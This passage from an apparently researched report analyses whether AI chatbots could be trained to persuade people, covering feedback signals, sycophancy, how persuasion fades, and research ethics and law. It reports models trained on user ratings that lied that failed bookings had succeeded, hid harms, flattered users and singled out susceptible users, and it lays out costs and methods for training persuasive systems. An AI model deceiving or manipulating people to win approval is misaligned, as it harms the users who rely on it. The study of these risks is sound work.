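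Neither experiment showed a statistically significant correlation between a chatbot version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

### How strong a link the experiments could have missed

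A correlation based on so few points is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 versions and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies. Pooling the two gives an interval of −0.37 to 0.51.

Noise also hides part of any real relationship. Chance errors in the measured effects pull the correlation towards zero:

r_measured ≈ r_true × √(R_a × R_s)

R_a is the share of the variation in attitudes between versions that is real rather than due to chance, and R_s is the same share for signing. The second experiment gives a rough value for R_s. If all eight strategies worked equally well, the test statistic for differences in signing would average 7. It was 22.4, so about 31% of the variation (7/22.4) was due to chance and R_s is about 0.69. The strategies differed more in their effects on attitudes, so R_a is probably higher, perhaps 0.9.

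With those values, even a perfect relationship would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.79. A correlation across eight strategies must exceed 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the second experiment would have missed a perfect relationship about one time in three.

Dividing the top of the pooled interval by 0.79 gives 0.65, so a fairly strong link between opinions and signing is still possible. However, the same people supplied both scores, so a version that happened to get more persuadable participants would do well on both, which biases the measured correlation upward. Researchers would need about 48 strategies with 1,000 people each to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.5. At these participants' pay, wages for the conversations would be roughly £67,000.

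### Facts change opinions more than they win signatures

The evidence about facts is firmer than the evidence about the overall correlation. In the first experiment, the instruction to give facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, the facts instruction was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other seven.

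Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, these ratings correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support (interval 0.65 to 0.96) and at −0.15 with the effect on signing (−0.61 to 0.39). Those intervals don't overlap, so learning new information probably matters more for opinions than for signatures.

A developer who trained a chatbot on opinion ratings would therefore push it towards a fact-heavy style and, on these figures, lose about a fifth of the extra signatures that other strategies win. This loss is smaller than a near-zero correlation suggests because all eight strategies increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the hardest part of getting people to act may be getting them to engage with the AI at all.

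The developer could also train on signatures directly, since they arrive within minutes. But the labels are noisy, because each person either signs or doesn't. Detecting a 4-point difference between two versions would take up to about 2,450 conversations per version, and finding the better one helps only a little if strategies differ by so few points. The strategy that got the most signatures let the model choose freely among the other seven. It beat the runner-up by 2.5 points, not much more than the standard error of about 2.

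### Doubters changed their opinions and supporters acted

The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, and raised signing mostly among those who did. This could be because people sign only once their support passes a threshold. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale has changed their opinion a lot but still has no reason to sign. Someone who starts at 6 has little room to move up and may only have needed a reason to act that day. The researchers checked whether this limited room had hidden attitude change among supporters and concluded that it had not. They present the difference between supporters and non-supporters as exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

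If persuasion shifts opinions mostly among doubters but gets signatures mostly from people who already agree, the choice of signal also determines whom a system learns to target. Opinion ratings reward converting doubters, which suits a campaign that needs new supporters. Signatures reward mobilizing existing supporters, and a system that could choose its audience would probably learn to seek them out, much as an advertising platform finds people who were already about to buy.

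Paid participants attended to these conversations and received the request immediately afterwards. The researchers describe all the actions they measured as requiring fairly little of participants, and they caution against assuming that the results extend to vaccination or diet.

### What chatbots learn from approval

A company with millions of users can easily collect approval ratings, but training on them can contribute to sycophancy, in which a model flatters users and agrees with them too readily. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

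OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user data, then started withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

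Thumbs ratings are fast and cheap to collect, and OpenAI has enough of them to average out most of the noise. But they were not a valid measure of what was good for users, who approved of answers that were bad for them. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own update. The update combined several changes, including one to the model's memory of past chats, and OpenAI published no test that separated their effects.

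Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of approval in simulation. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds of conversation and retraining. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to please them:

- When users asked political questions, it agreed with whatever opinion they seemed to hold, however extreme.
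- When a booking failed, it told users that it had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were considering something harmful, it left out the drawbacks if going ahead would make them rate it more highly.

In simulated therapy conversations run by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. It identified those users from clues in the conversation and treated the others normally. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change. The researchers chose situations where they expected harmful behaviour and programmed simulated users to reward it, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from flawed ratings, but not how often real users give them.

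In the political case, agreement earned the best rating, so the model learned to agree with the user and learned nothing about changing opinions. In the booking case, it learned to change the user's plans because they stood in the way of a good rating. A system trained on approval therefore learns to persuade only when changing the user's mind produces a better rating. This makes approval a poor signal for training a propagandist, who needs to move people towards a position they currently reject.

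### Agreement makes people surer of what they already think

Agreeable chatbots affect beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Some talked with a sycophantic model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest with a non-sycophantic one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

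Approval and belief moved together here, toward what people already thought. The study compared two AI models and had no group that talked to neither, so the difference may come partly from the other model making people doubt themselves. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports the same reluctance to repair conflicts after a single conversation.

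*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical person would respond this way. Suppose someone holds a hypothesis h*, and the AI picks examples d that the hypothesis predicts instead of examples typical of the world. By Bayes' rule, each example changes the odds of h* against a rival h′ by the ratio p(d|h*)/p(d|h′). When d comes from p(d|h*), the logarithm of that ratio is never negative on average:

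E[ log p(d|h*) − log p(d|h′) ] ≥ 0

The person's confidence tends to grow whether or not h* is true, unless they realize that the AI is selecting the examples. The AI doesn't have to say anything false. In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind number sequences. Every example the AI gave fitted the true rule, but people still became strongly committed to beliefs with little evidence behind them.

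More agreement doesn't always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

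Participants nevertheless gave the objective version the lowest ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the uninstructed version, which scored at least as well as the two sycophantic versions. The uninstructed version may already be agreeable enough that extra flattery does not raise ratings. Too much flattery may even backfire, since some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) wrote that they found an overly agreeable AI insincere or manipulative and trusted it less.

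Naveed and Fain's results on opinions are consistent with approval and persuasion diverging. The objective version of the chatbot, which people liked least, was the most likely to make them less sure. It lowered their confidence in 13.9% of discussions, against 3.6% for the uninstructed version, and shifted them 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the statement under discussion. People changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions whichever version they talked with, but with about 150 discussions per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more in that rate. The number of exchanges per discussion hardly differed between versions (3.28 to 3.57), so conversation length wouldn't have shown which version was making people reconsider.

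### Feeds ranked by attention

Social media platforms have trained ranking systems on attention for much longer than chatbot companies have. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten the algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The algorithm chose posts by predicting engagement, such as replies and viewing time. Users then rated every post without knowing which set it came from.

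Compared with the latest posts, the posts Twitter's algorithm chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (each by 0.24 standard deviations), and they made readers feel worse about that side (by 0.17). Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's posts slightly more overall (by 0.06) but its political posts less (by 0.18). In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on. Attention was therefore a poor guide to which political posts people say they want, though a reasonable one to what keeps them reading.

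Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the posts users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Its effect on how readers felt about either side didn't differ significantly from the engagement feed's. So stated preferences may reinforce existing opinions too, although each user had only about twenty posts to choose from. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults. The news feeds they arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, but had just as much variety of political viewpoint.

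Ratings of single posts can't show whether a feed changes opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by randomly assigning 4,965 US users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change.

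Engagement rose and opinions shifted in that group, but one needn't have caused the other. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, so the shift in opinions probably came from what people read. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed lowered engagement but left political attitudes unchanged.

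A ranking system can evidently change opinions as a side effect of holding attention. But its score doesn't depend on which way opinions shift, so it isn't trained to move them towards a chosen position.

### Which signals predict which outcomes

| Signal | Outcome | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion rating straight after a chat | Signing a petition | No clear link across 23 versions of a chatbot, but a true correlation of 0.65 is possible (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) |
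| Feeling of having learned something | Opinion change | Strong link across versions, about 0.85 in both experiments (same source) |
| Feeling of having learned something | Signing a petition | No sign of a link, about −0.15 (same source) |
| Approval of a chatbot | Confidence in one's own view | Both higher with a sycophantic model (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Approval of a chatbot | Accuracy under pressure | The most accurate version got the lowest ratings, though accuracy came from separate tests (Naveed and Fain) |
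| Engagement with a feed | Wanting to see the posts | Weakly positive overall, negative for political posts (Milli and colleagues) |
| Engagement with a feed | Policy opinions | Both rose when X's algorithm was switched on, but opinions didn't fall when it was switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) |
| Visits to an advertiser's website | Purchases | 10% more visitors typically meant 5% to 7% more buyers (Johnson and colleagues) |
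| Click on a phishing email | Payment to the scammer | No credible estimate (Heiding and colleagues) |

None of these experiments tests Barnes's suggestion that an AI could first earn someone's trust and then use it. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the agreeable model more, which fits the first half of her argument. To test the second half, researchers could give people either an agreeable or a frank assistant for several weeks, then have both assistants argue for the same unwelcome position. If the agreeable assistant were more persuasive, approval and return visits would be useful signals for training an AI to persuade people over time, even though they are of little use for training it to persuade someone in a single conversation.

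## How persuasion fades, and the problem of delayed rewards

An AI can keep someone persuaded only if the effects last or the person comes back before they wear off. Few researchers have measured how quickly the effects fade, because that means finding the same people again weeks or months later. Most who have measured this for political opinions found that people drifted most of the way back to their earlier views.

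### How much remains

A separate experiment on US voters closely matches Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In late summer 2024, the psychologist David Rand and his team had over 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots moved Harris voters almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, says that roughly a third of the effect, or about one point, remained a month later.

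*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in its three opinion studies rated the same issues again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a person, so dropouts probably don't explain the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 pp.

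The AI's fundraising conversations initially raised donations to Save the Children by 21 percentage points. About 4.5 months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to give. The researchers detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the professional canvassers.

Beliefs in conspiracy theories seem to be an exception. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), talking with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed lowered people's belief in it by about 20%. Nieman Lab quotes the paper's claim that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

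*Science* has since issued an expression of concern about that result because the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. A news release by Phelan for the journal's publisher says that the screening rules in the article didn't match those in the analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, and their summary still gives a 20% reduction and an effect at two months. However, only the first of their two experiments had follow-ups, and it has 748 people in the corrected data.

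Conspiracy beliefs may stay weaker after a chatbot conversation because few people around the participant repeat the evidence that the chatbot refuted. Someone who changes their mind about a tax goes back to the same newspapers and friends, and may hear the old arguments again. Nobody has tested this explanation against alternatives, such as the chatbot's answers being better tailored to the belief.

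Two smaller experiments also found no fading, but they measured only two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be wrong, and the gain among 400 participants was the same 14 days later. The uncertainty in that estimate still allows a loss of almost half, so it can't rule out an effect that shrinks to 40% of its original size in a month, which would lose only about 35% in two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a slightly larger effect on moral judgments after two weeks than immediately, but it had only about 50 participants and the two-week result barely reached significance (p = 0.043).

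Field evidence on whether persuasion lasts is mixed. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites earlier experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations. Kalla and Broockman found some persuasive effect when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but it decayed.

### Fading slows down

If an effect lost the same proportion every month, the share left after t months would be

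R(t) = R(1)^t

If 40% of the effect remains after one month and it keeps fading at that rate, only 0.4¹⁰, or 0.01%, would remain after ten months. The AI's 12.9 pp effect would have shrunk to about 0.001 pp. The follow-up found 1.9 pp, and even the bottom of its interval is about 300 times the predicted effect.

Some curves fit both measurements and others can't. The table uses 40% at one month and 15% at ten (1.9 out of 12.9).

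| Curve | Left after 1 month | After 3 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fading, fitted to one month | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Steady fading, fitted to ten months | 83% | 56% | 15% |
| Fast fading down to a permanent 15% | 40% | 17% | 15% |
| Fading that keeps slowing, 0.40 × t^(−0.43) | 40% | 25% | 15% |

Steady fading could be right only if the people in *AI out-persuades expert humans* had kept about 83% of the effect after a month, twice the share that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The two experiments do differ in ways that could affect persistence:

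- Hackenburg and colleagues followed up only conversations with GPT-4o, which used eight different strategies. The later experiments used several newer models, all instructed to give information.
- Champion debaters chose the issues in the later experiments, picking positions they expected to argue well.
- Some people in the later experiments discussed the same issue in more than one study, which may have reinforced the change.
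- Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed participants straight after the conversation, which may have made some of them discount what they had heard.

The choice of issues and the repeated discussions probably matter most, since both could give people more reason to keep their new opinion. The variation in follow-up times matters little, because steady fading would leave only 1% of the effect after five months, and including some earlier follow-ups can't explain the 1.9 pp. The voter experiment, in a different country and on a different subject, also found about a third of the effect left after a month, which makes 83% look unlikely. It is more plausible that fading slows over time.

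The average effect of persuasion can fall fast and then slowly even if each person's change fades steadily. This happens when some people lose the change within days and others over years, because the quick losses come first.

One of the last two curves in the table leaves the persuader with a permanent gain, and the other eventually loses it. After three months, the gain would be about 2.2 pp under the first and 3.2 pp under the second. Telling them apart at that point would take about 6,300 returning people per group, assuming as before that ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points.

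### What a ten-month label costs

A developer who wants lasting persuasion could train on the later ratings. By the power formula used earlier, detecting a 2 pp effect requires about 1,600 people per group to answer the follow-up. If 69% return, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, each group needs about 2,300 conversations, which is affordable.

Training depends on comparing versions, though, and the differences between versions also fade. If they shrink in proportion to the effect, the number of people needed to detect them grows by a factor of 1/R², where R is the share remaining. The next table applies this to the 2.32 pp that the reward model added to the Llama models' persuasive effect, assuming 69% of people return at either follow-up.

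| When people rate | Difference left | Ratings needed per version | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.32 pp | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| After one month | 0.93 pp | 7,300 | 10,600 |
| After ten months | 0.34 pp | 54,000 | 79,000 |

At £1.80 a conversation, comparing two versions costs about £4,200 in wages with immediate ratings and about £284,000 with ten-month ratings, excluding pay for the follow-up survey.

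The true number of people needed is probably higher, because a person's first rating predicts their rating ten months later less well than their rating ten minutes later. In the earlier example with a spread of 30 points, if the correlation between the two ratings falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the adjusted spread rises from 18 to 24 points and the number of people needed rises by nearly 80%.

Individual labels become almost useless. If only 15% of the difference between conversations remains, the conversation's share of the variation in ratings falls from about 1% to about 0.02%. Dropout also matters more, since the 0.6 pp bias calculated earlier for a 3% gap in dropout rates would be nearly twice the difference the developer is looking for.

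After the first ten months, a developer who starts new conversations every day will receive new labels every day, so the delay doesn't reduce the supply. But each label will be for a conversation that took place ten months earlier. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model that produced it, and the political arguments may have changed as well. A developer who waits for the result of each change before trying the next can complete about one round a year.

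### Ranking by the immediate effect

The easiest way to handle the delay is to ignore it, which works if the versions that persuade most immediately also persuade most later. Immediate ratings then rank them correctly, and the developer doesn't need a follow-up.

Immediate ratings can be a better guide to lasting persuasion than delayed ratings, even if immediate and lasting effects don't match perfectly. Suppose versions of a chatbot differ by about 2 points in their immediate effect and 0.3 points in their lasting effect, and the developer has 1,000 ratings of each version at both times. The immediate ratings would correlate at about 0.95 with the true immediate effects, while the ten-month ratings would correlate at only about 0.43 with the true lasting effects. The immediate ratings would then be the better guide as long as the true immediate and lasting effects correlate above about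 0.45.

The correlation could easily be lower than that. If part of each immediate shift is politeness or a passing impression, and versions differ mainly in that part, a developer who picks the highest-scoring version will mostly be selecting for an effect that fades.

*AI out-persuades expert humans* offers the best evidence that the order of persuaders holds over time. The AI was more persuasive than the humans immediately and still led months later, and it kept at least as large a share of its effect as they did (14% against 5%). The researchers had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of counterarguments, and attitudes formed with little scrutiny tend to fade faster. But the study compared two very different kinds of persuader, so it doesn't show that small differences between similar chatbots last.

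The only experiment with several AI versions and a long follow-up gives a weaker answer. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) had 576 Americans choose between pairs of products in a mock shop, where one product in each pair had less packaging. Beforehand, some talked with an animated character, some typed to a text chatbot, and a control group did neither.

| Version | Extra greener choices out of four, immediately | Two months later |
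|---|---|---|
| Simulated Greta Thunberg | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Beluga whale | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Simulated Emma Watson | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The Thunberg character did best at first and the whale did best later. Across all five versions the two columns correlate at 0.83, but that depends heavily on the text chatbot, which had no effect at either time. Among the four characters the correlation is 0.42, but four points are too few for that to mean much. The differences between characters weren't statistically significant at either time, and only 287 people returned. Some of them had also repeated their assigned conversation in between, so the later scores reflect more than fading. The experiment shows that immediate results can separate a version that works from one that doesn't, but not whether they rank the working versions correctly.

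### Learning a short-term substitute

A developer could also run a few long studies to learn which early measurements predict lasting change. These might include the immediate rating, how confident the person feels and whether they can restate the argument. A model fitted to the long studies would forecast the later rating from the early measurements, and the developer would train on the forecast.

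Forecasting lasting effects from early measurements works only if those measurements capture whatever makes an effect last, and if the relationship between the two holds for new versions of the chatbot. The second condition is harder to meet, because training changes the chatbot in whatever way raises the forecast. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* shows how a plausible substitute can fail. People's sense of having learned something closely tracked changes in their opinions but did not track signatures at all.

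Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn found that people's intentions right after the first session, such as using less water or buying refillable products, predicted what they reported doing two months later, after adjusting for their earlier habits. But some people are more inclined to follow through, so this link would appear even if no chatbot had affected anyone. An early measure that substitutes for a delayed reward has to predict which version of a chatbot causes more lasting change, which is harder than predicting which people will behave differently.

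The data from *AI out-persuades expert humans* could support a first attempt at finding predictors of lasting persuasion, since participants rated their persuaders after the conversation and many rated the issue again months later. But the data would be enough to find only crude predictors, because the standard error on the lasting effect of the AI as a whole is about 0.7 percentage points, more than twice the assumed difference between versions.

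A rating taken after a week or two may be a better substitute. Costello and colleagues contacted participants after ten days as well as after two months. By ten days, people have less reason to rate the conversation favorably out of politeness. If 40% of an effect survives a month, around 70% to 75% survives ten days, so the developer needs about twice as many ratings as immediately after the chat, compared with 46 times as many at ten months. The developer would still have to use a few longer studies to check that the ten-day ranking holds.

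### Repeating the conversation

Barnes replied that a persuader may never need lasting effects if people keep coming back. Suppose effects add up, with each conversation adding 10 points and 40% of the total remaining a month later. With one conversation a month, the total would settle at about 16.7 points after each conversation and 6.7 just before the next.

The assumption that effects add up is doubtful. A second conversation may repeat arguments the person has already heard, and someone who has moved towards the chatbot's position has less room to move further. *AI out-persuades expert humans* leaves repeated conversations to future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help. People discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, and researchers measured persuasion in every session. In Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's final session, no group's choices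 improved significantly more than the control group's, partly because many people had already reached the maximum score. Before that session began, half of the whale group had chosen the greener product every time.

Repetition also means the developer has to train the chatbot to keep its audience as well as persuade it. Half of the participants in *Whale You Go Green?* didn't complete a usable follow-up. Return visits and immediate shifts can both be measured quickly, so the developer no longer needs a delayed label, but the approach depends on people voluntarily returning to a chatbot that argues with them.

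Fundraisers, scammers and petition organizers need the effect to last only until the person acts, often a few minutes, so they don't need to repeat the message. An election campaign may not be able to avoid the problem of fading by saving its conversations for the final days, because Kalla and Broockman found little sign that contact close to a general election persuades anyone. A campaign may therefore have to choose between reaching voters early, when they can still be persuaded, and reaching them late enough for the change to last until they vote.

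## Legal and ethical limits on experimenting with people

The rules on experimenting with people depend on who runs the experiment. A university researcher usually needs a committee's approval and each participant's consent, while a company that tests two versions of a product on its users often needs neither. Criminals ignore the rules. If the rules slow the collection of persuasion data, they may slow it most for the people least likely to misuse it.

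### Ethics review and paid volunteers

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained approval from ethics review committees at the Oxford Internet Institute, MIT, and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where several of the researchers work. All participants gave informed consent.

Review boards allow some concealment. In the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the AI hid its aim and the researchers debriefed participants afterwards. The only approval they list came from the AI Security Institute's board, which was reviewing the institute's own researchers.

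Data collection was fast even with consent and review. The first petition experiment collected responses from 8,000 people in six days. At that pace, collecting the 56,283 conversations used for the reward model would take about six weeks. Approval takes time before the first conversation but adds almost no time to each later one.

Ethics review limits which outcomes researchers can measure. Participants in persuasion experiments have given away part of a bonus that the researchers paid them, or signed a petition. No committee would let researchers test how well a chatbot can talk people out of their savings. Consent also has the drawback that participants know they are in a study.

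### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided that problem by not telling the forum's users about their experiment. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. On some accounts, the researchers posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

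A second AI read the posting history of the people the accounts replied to and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so the replies could appeal to them personally. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the AI's instructions, which falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data.

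Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the researchers' defence. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it.

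A draft of their paper claimed that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. That figure deserves little weight, because the draft did not go through peer review. Some of the accounts also used false identities, so part of their advantage may have come from invented experience rather than better arguments. Most replies on the forum change nobody's mind, so a large ratio can come from a small difference in the number of people persuaded.

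The forum's moderators told its users about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, saying that the risks to users were minimal and that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the value of its findings. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said that the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts used in the experiment. Within days, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

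An ethics committee had told the researchers in advance that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", and advised them to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The university has since promised stricter reviews and says it will consult online communities before future experiments.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone, and said they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

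The experiment was also a slow way to collect feedback. In four months, it produced about as many comments as the petition researchers collected conversations, with consent, in a day. But it let the Zurich team observe people defending their own views in their own time, which a paid survey can't reproduce. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking with people after the experiment. If they don't, the deltas they award will be weaker evidence of which arguments work.

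### Facebook and the terms-of-service route

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment that hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users without asking their permission. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was 0.1 percentage points lower, and the share of negative words was slightly higher. The effect was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations.

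Each of the four groups had about 155,000 people who posted that week. By the power formula used earlier, groups of that size are large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20. Facebook did not pay these 620,000 people. At the rate used earlier, paying them for even a nine-minute task would have cost about £1.1 million.

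The journal *PNAS* published the results in June 2014, and an outcry followed. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* lists the two main objections: users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and the study had no proper independent review. The paper, by a Facebook data scientist and two co-authors with Cornell ties, argued that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell's review board had decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for its own purposes.

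A month later, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. These are best practices under the Common Rule, the US government's standard for research on people, but Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule.

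*Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, by Fiske and Hauser, describes a gap between universities and companies. The Common Rule covers almost all academic research in the United States, but commercial experiments are "ubiquitous and invisible", and users' only protection is agreements that they typically don't read. Even under the Common Rule, a review board can waive consent for minimal-risk research that researchers couldn't practicably do otherwise.

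Most of the company data described so far came through this commercial route. TikTok showed viewers randomly chosen advertisements without asking them, and the users in OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o were using the product as usual.

Phishing exercises fall between full consent and none, since a test would measure very little if everyone knew when to expect it. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had agreed only to receive marketing emails, and the university in Czybik and colleagues' experiment announced the exercise but did not say which emails were part of it. In commercial exercises, the employer authorizes the test on its staff's behalf.

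### What the law prohibits

The European Union has the most direct legal limit on AI persuasion. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans an AI practice only if it meets four conditions at once:

- A company or person places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
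- The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The fine for violating the AI Act's ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* advises authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are so severe. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that those guidelines aren't binding.

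The Commission warns that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for example because such techniques exploit human feedback during reinforcement learning. The ban can still apply in that case, but not if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The Commission's examples of potential harm include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent on it.

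The EU AI Act doesn't cover research and development before a system reaches the market. The Commission says developers may at that stage test techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. A company could therefore pay volunteers to talk with a manipulative chatbot in a controlled study and train on the results, as long as it followed data-protection law and recognized ethical standards. The Act's ban on manipulative AI would apply if the company released the chatbot and it was likely to cause significant harm.

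The harm condition also excludes most ordinary persuasion. Under *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban took effect while the Zurich experiment was running, but it probably would not have covered the experiment, because the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and it would be hard to show that a Reddit reply had caused significant harm.

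Older laws cover more in some cases. EU consumer law prohibits misleading or aggressive sales practices that are likely to change a buyer's decision, without requiring significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Digital Services Act also cover some manipulative practices. Under the GDPR, an organization needs a legal basis to process personal data, and information about ethnicity or political opinions has extra protection. The Zurich team's profiling involved both kinds of information. A chatbot company that wanted to train on its users' changing political views would face the same stricter conditions. These conditions seldom apply to a record of clicks on shoe advertisements.

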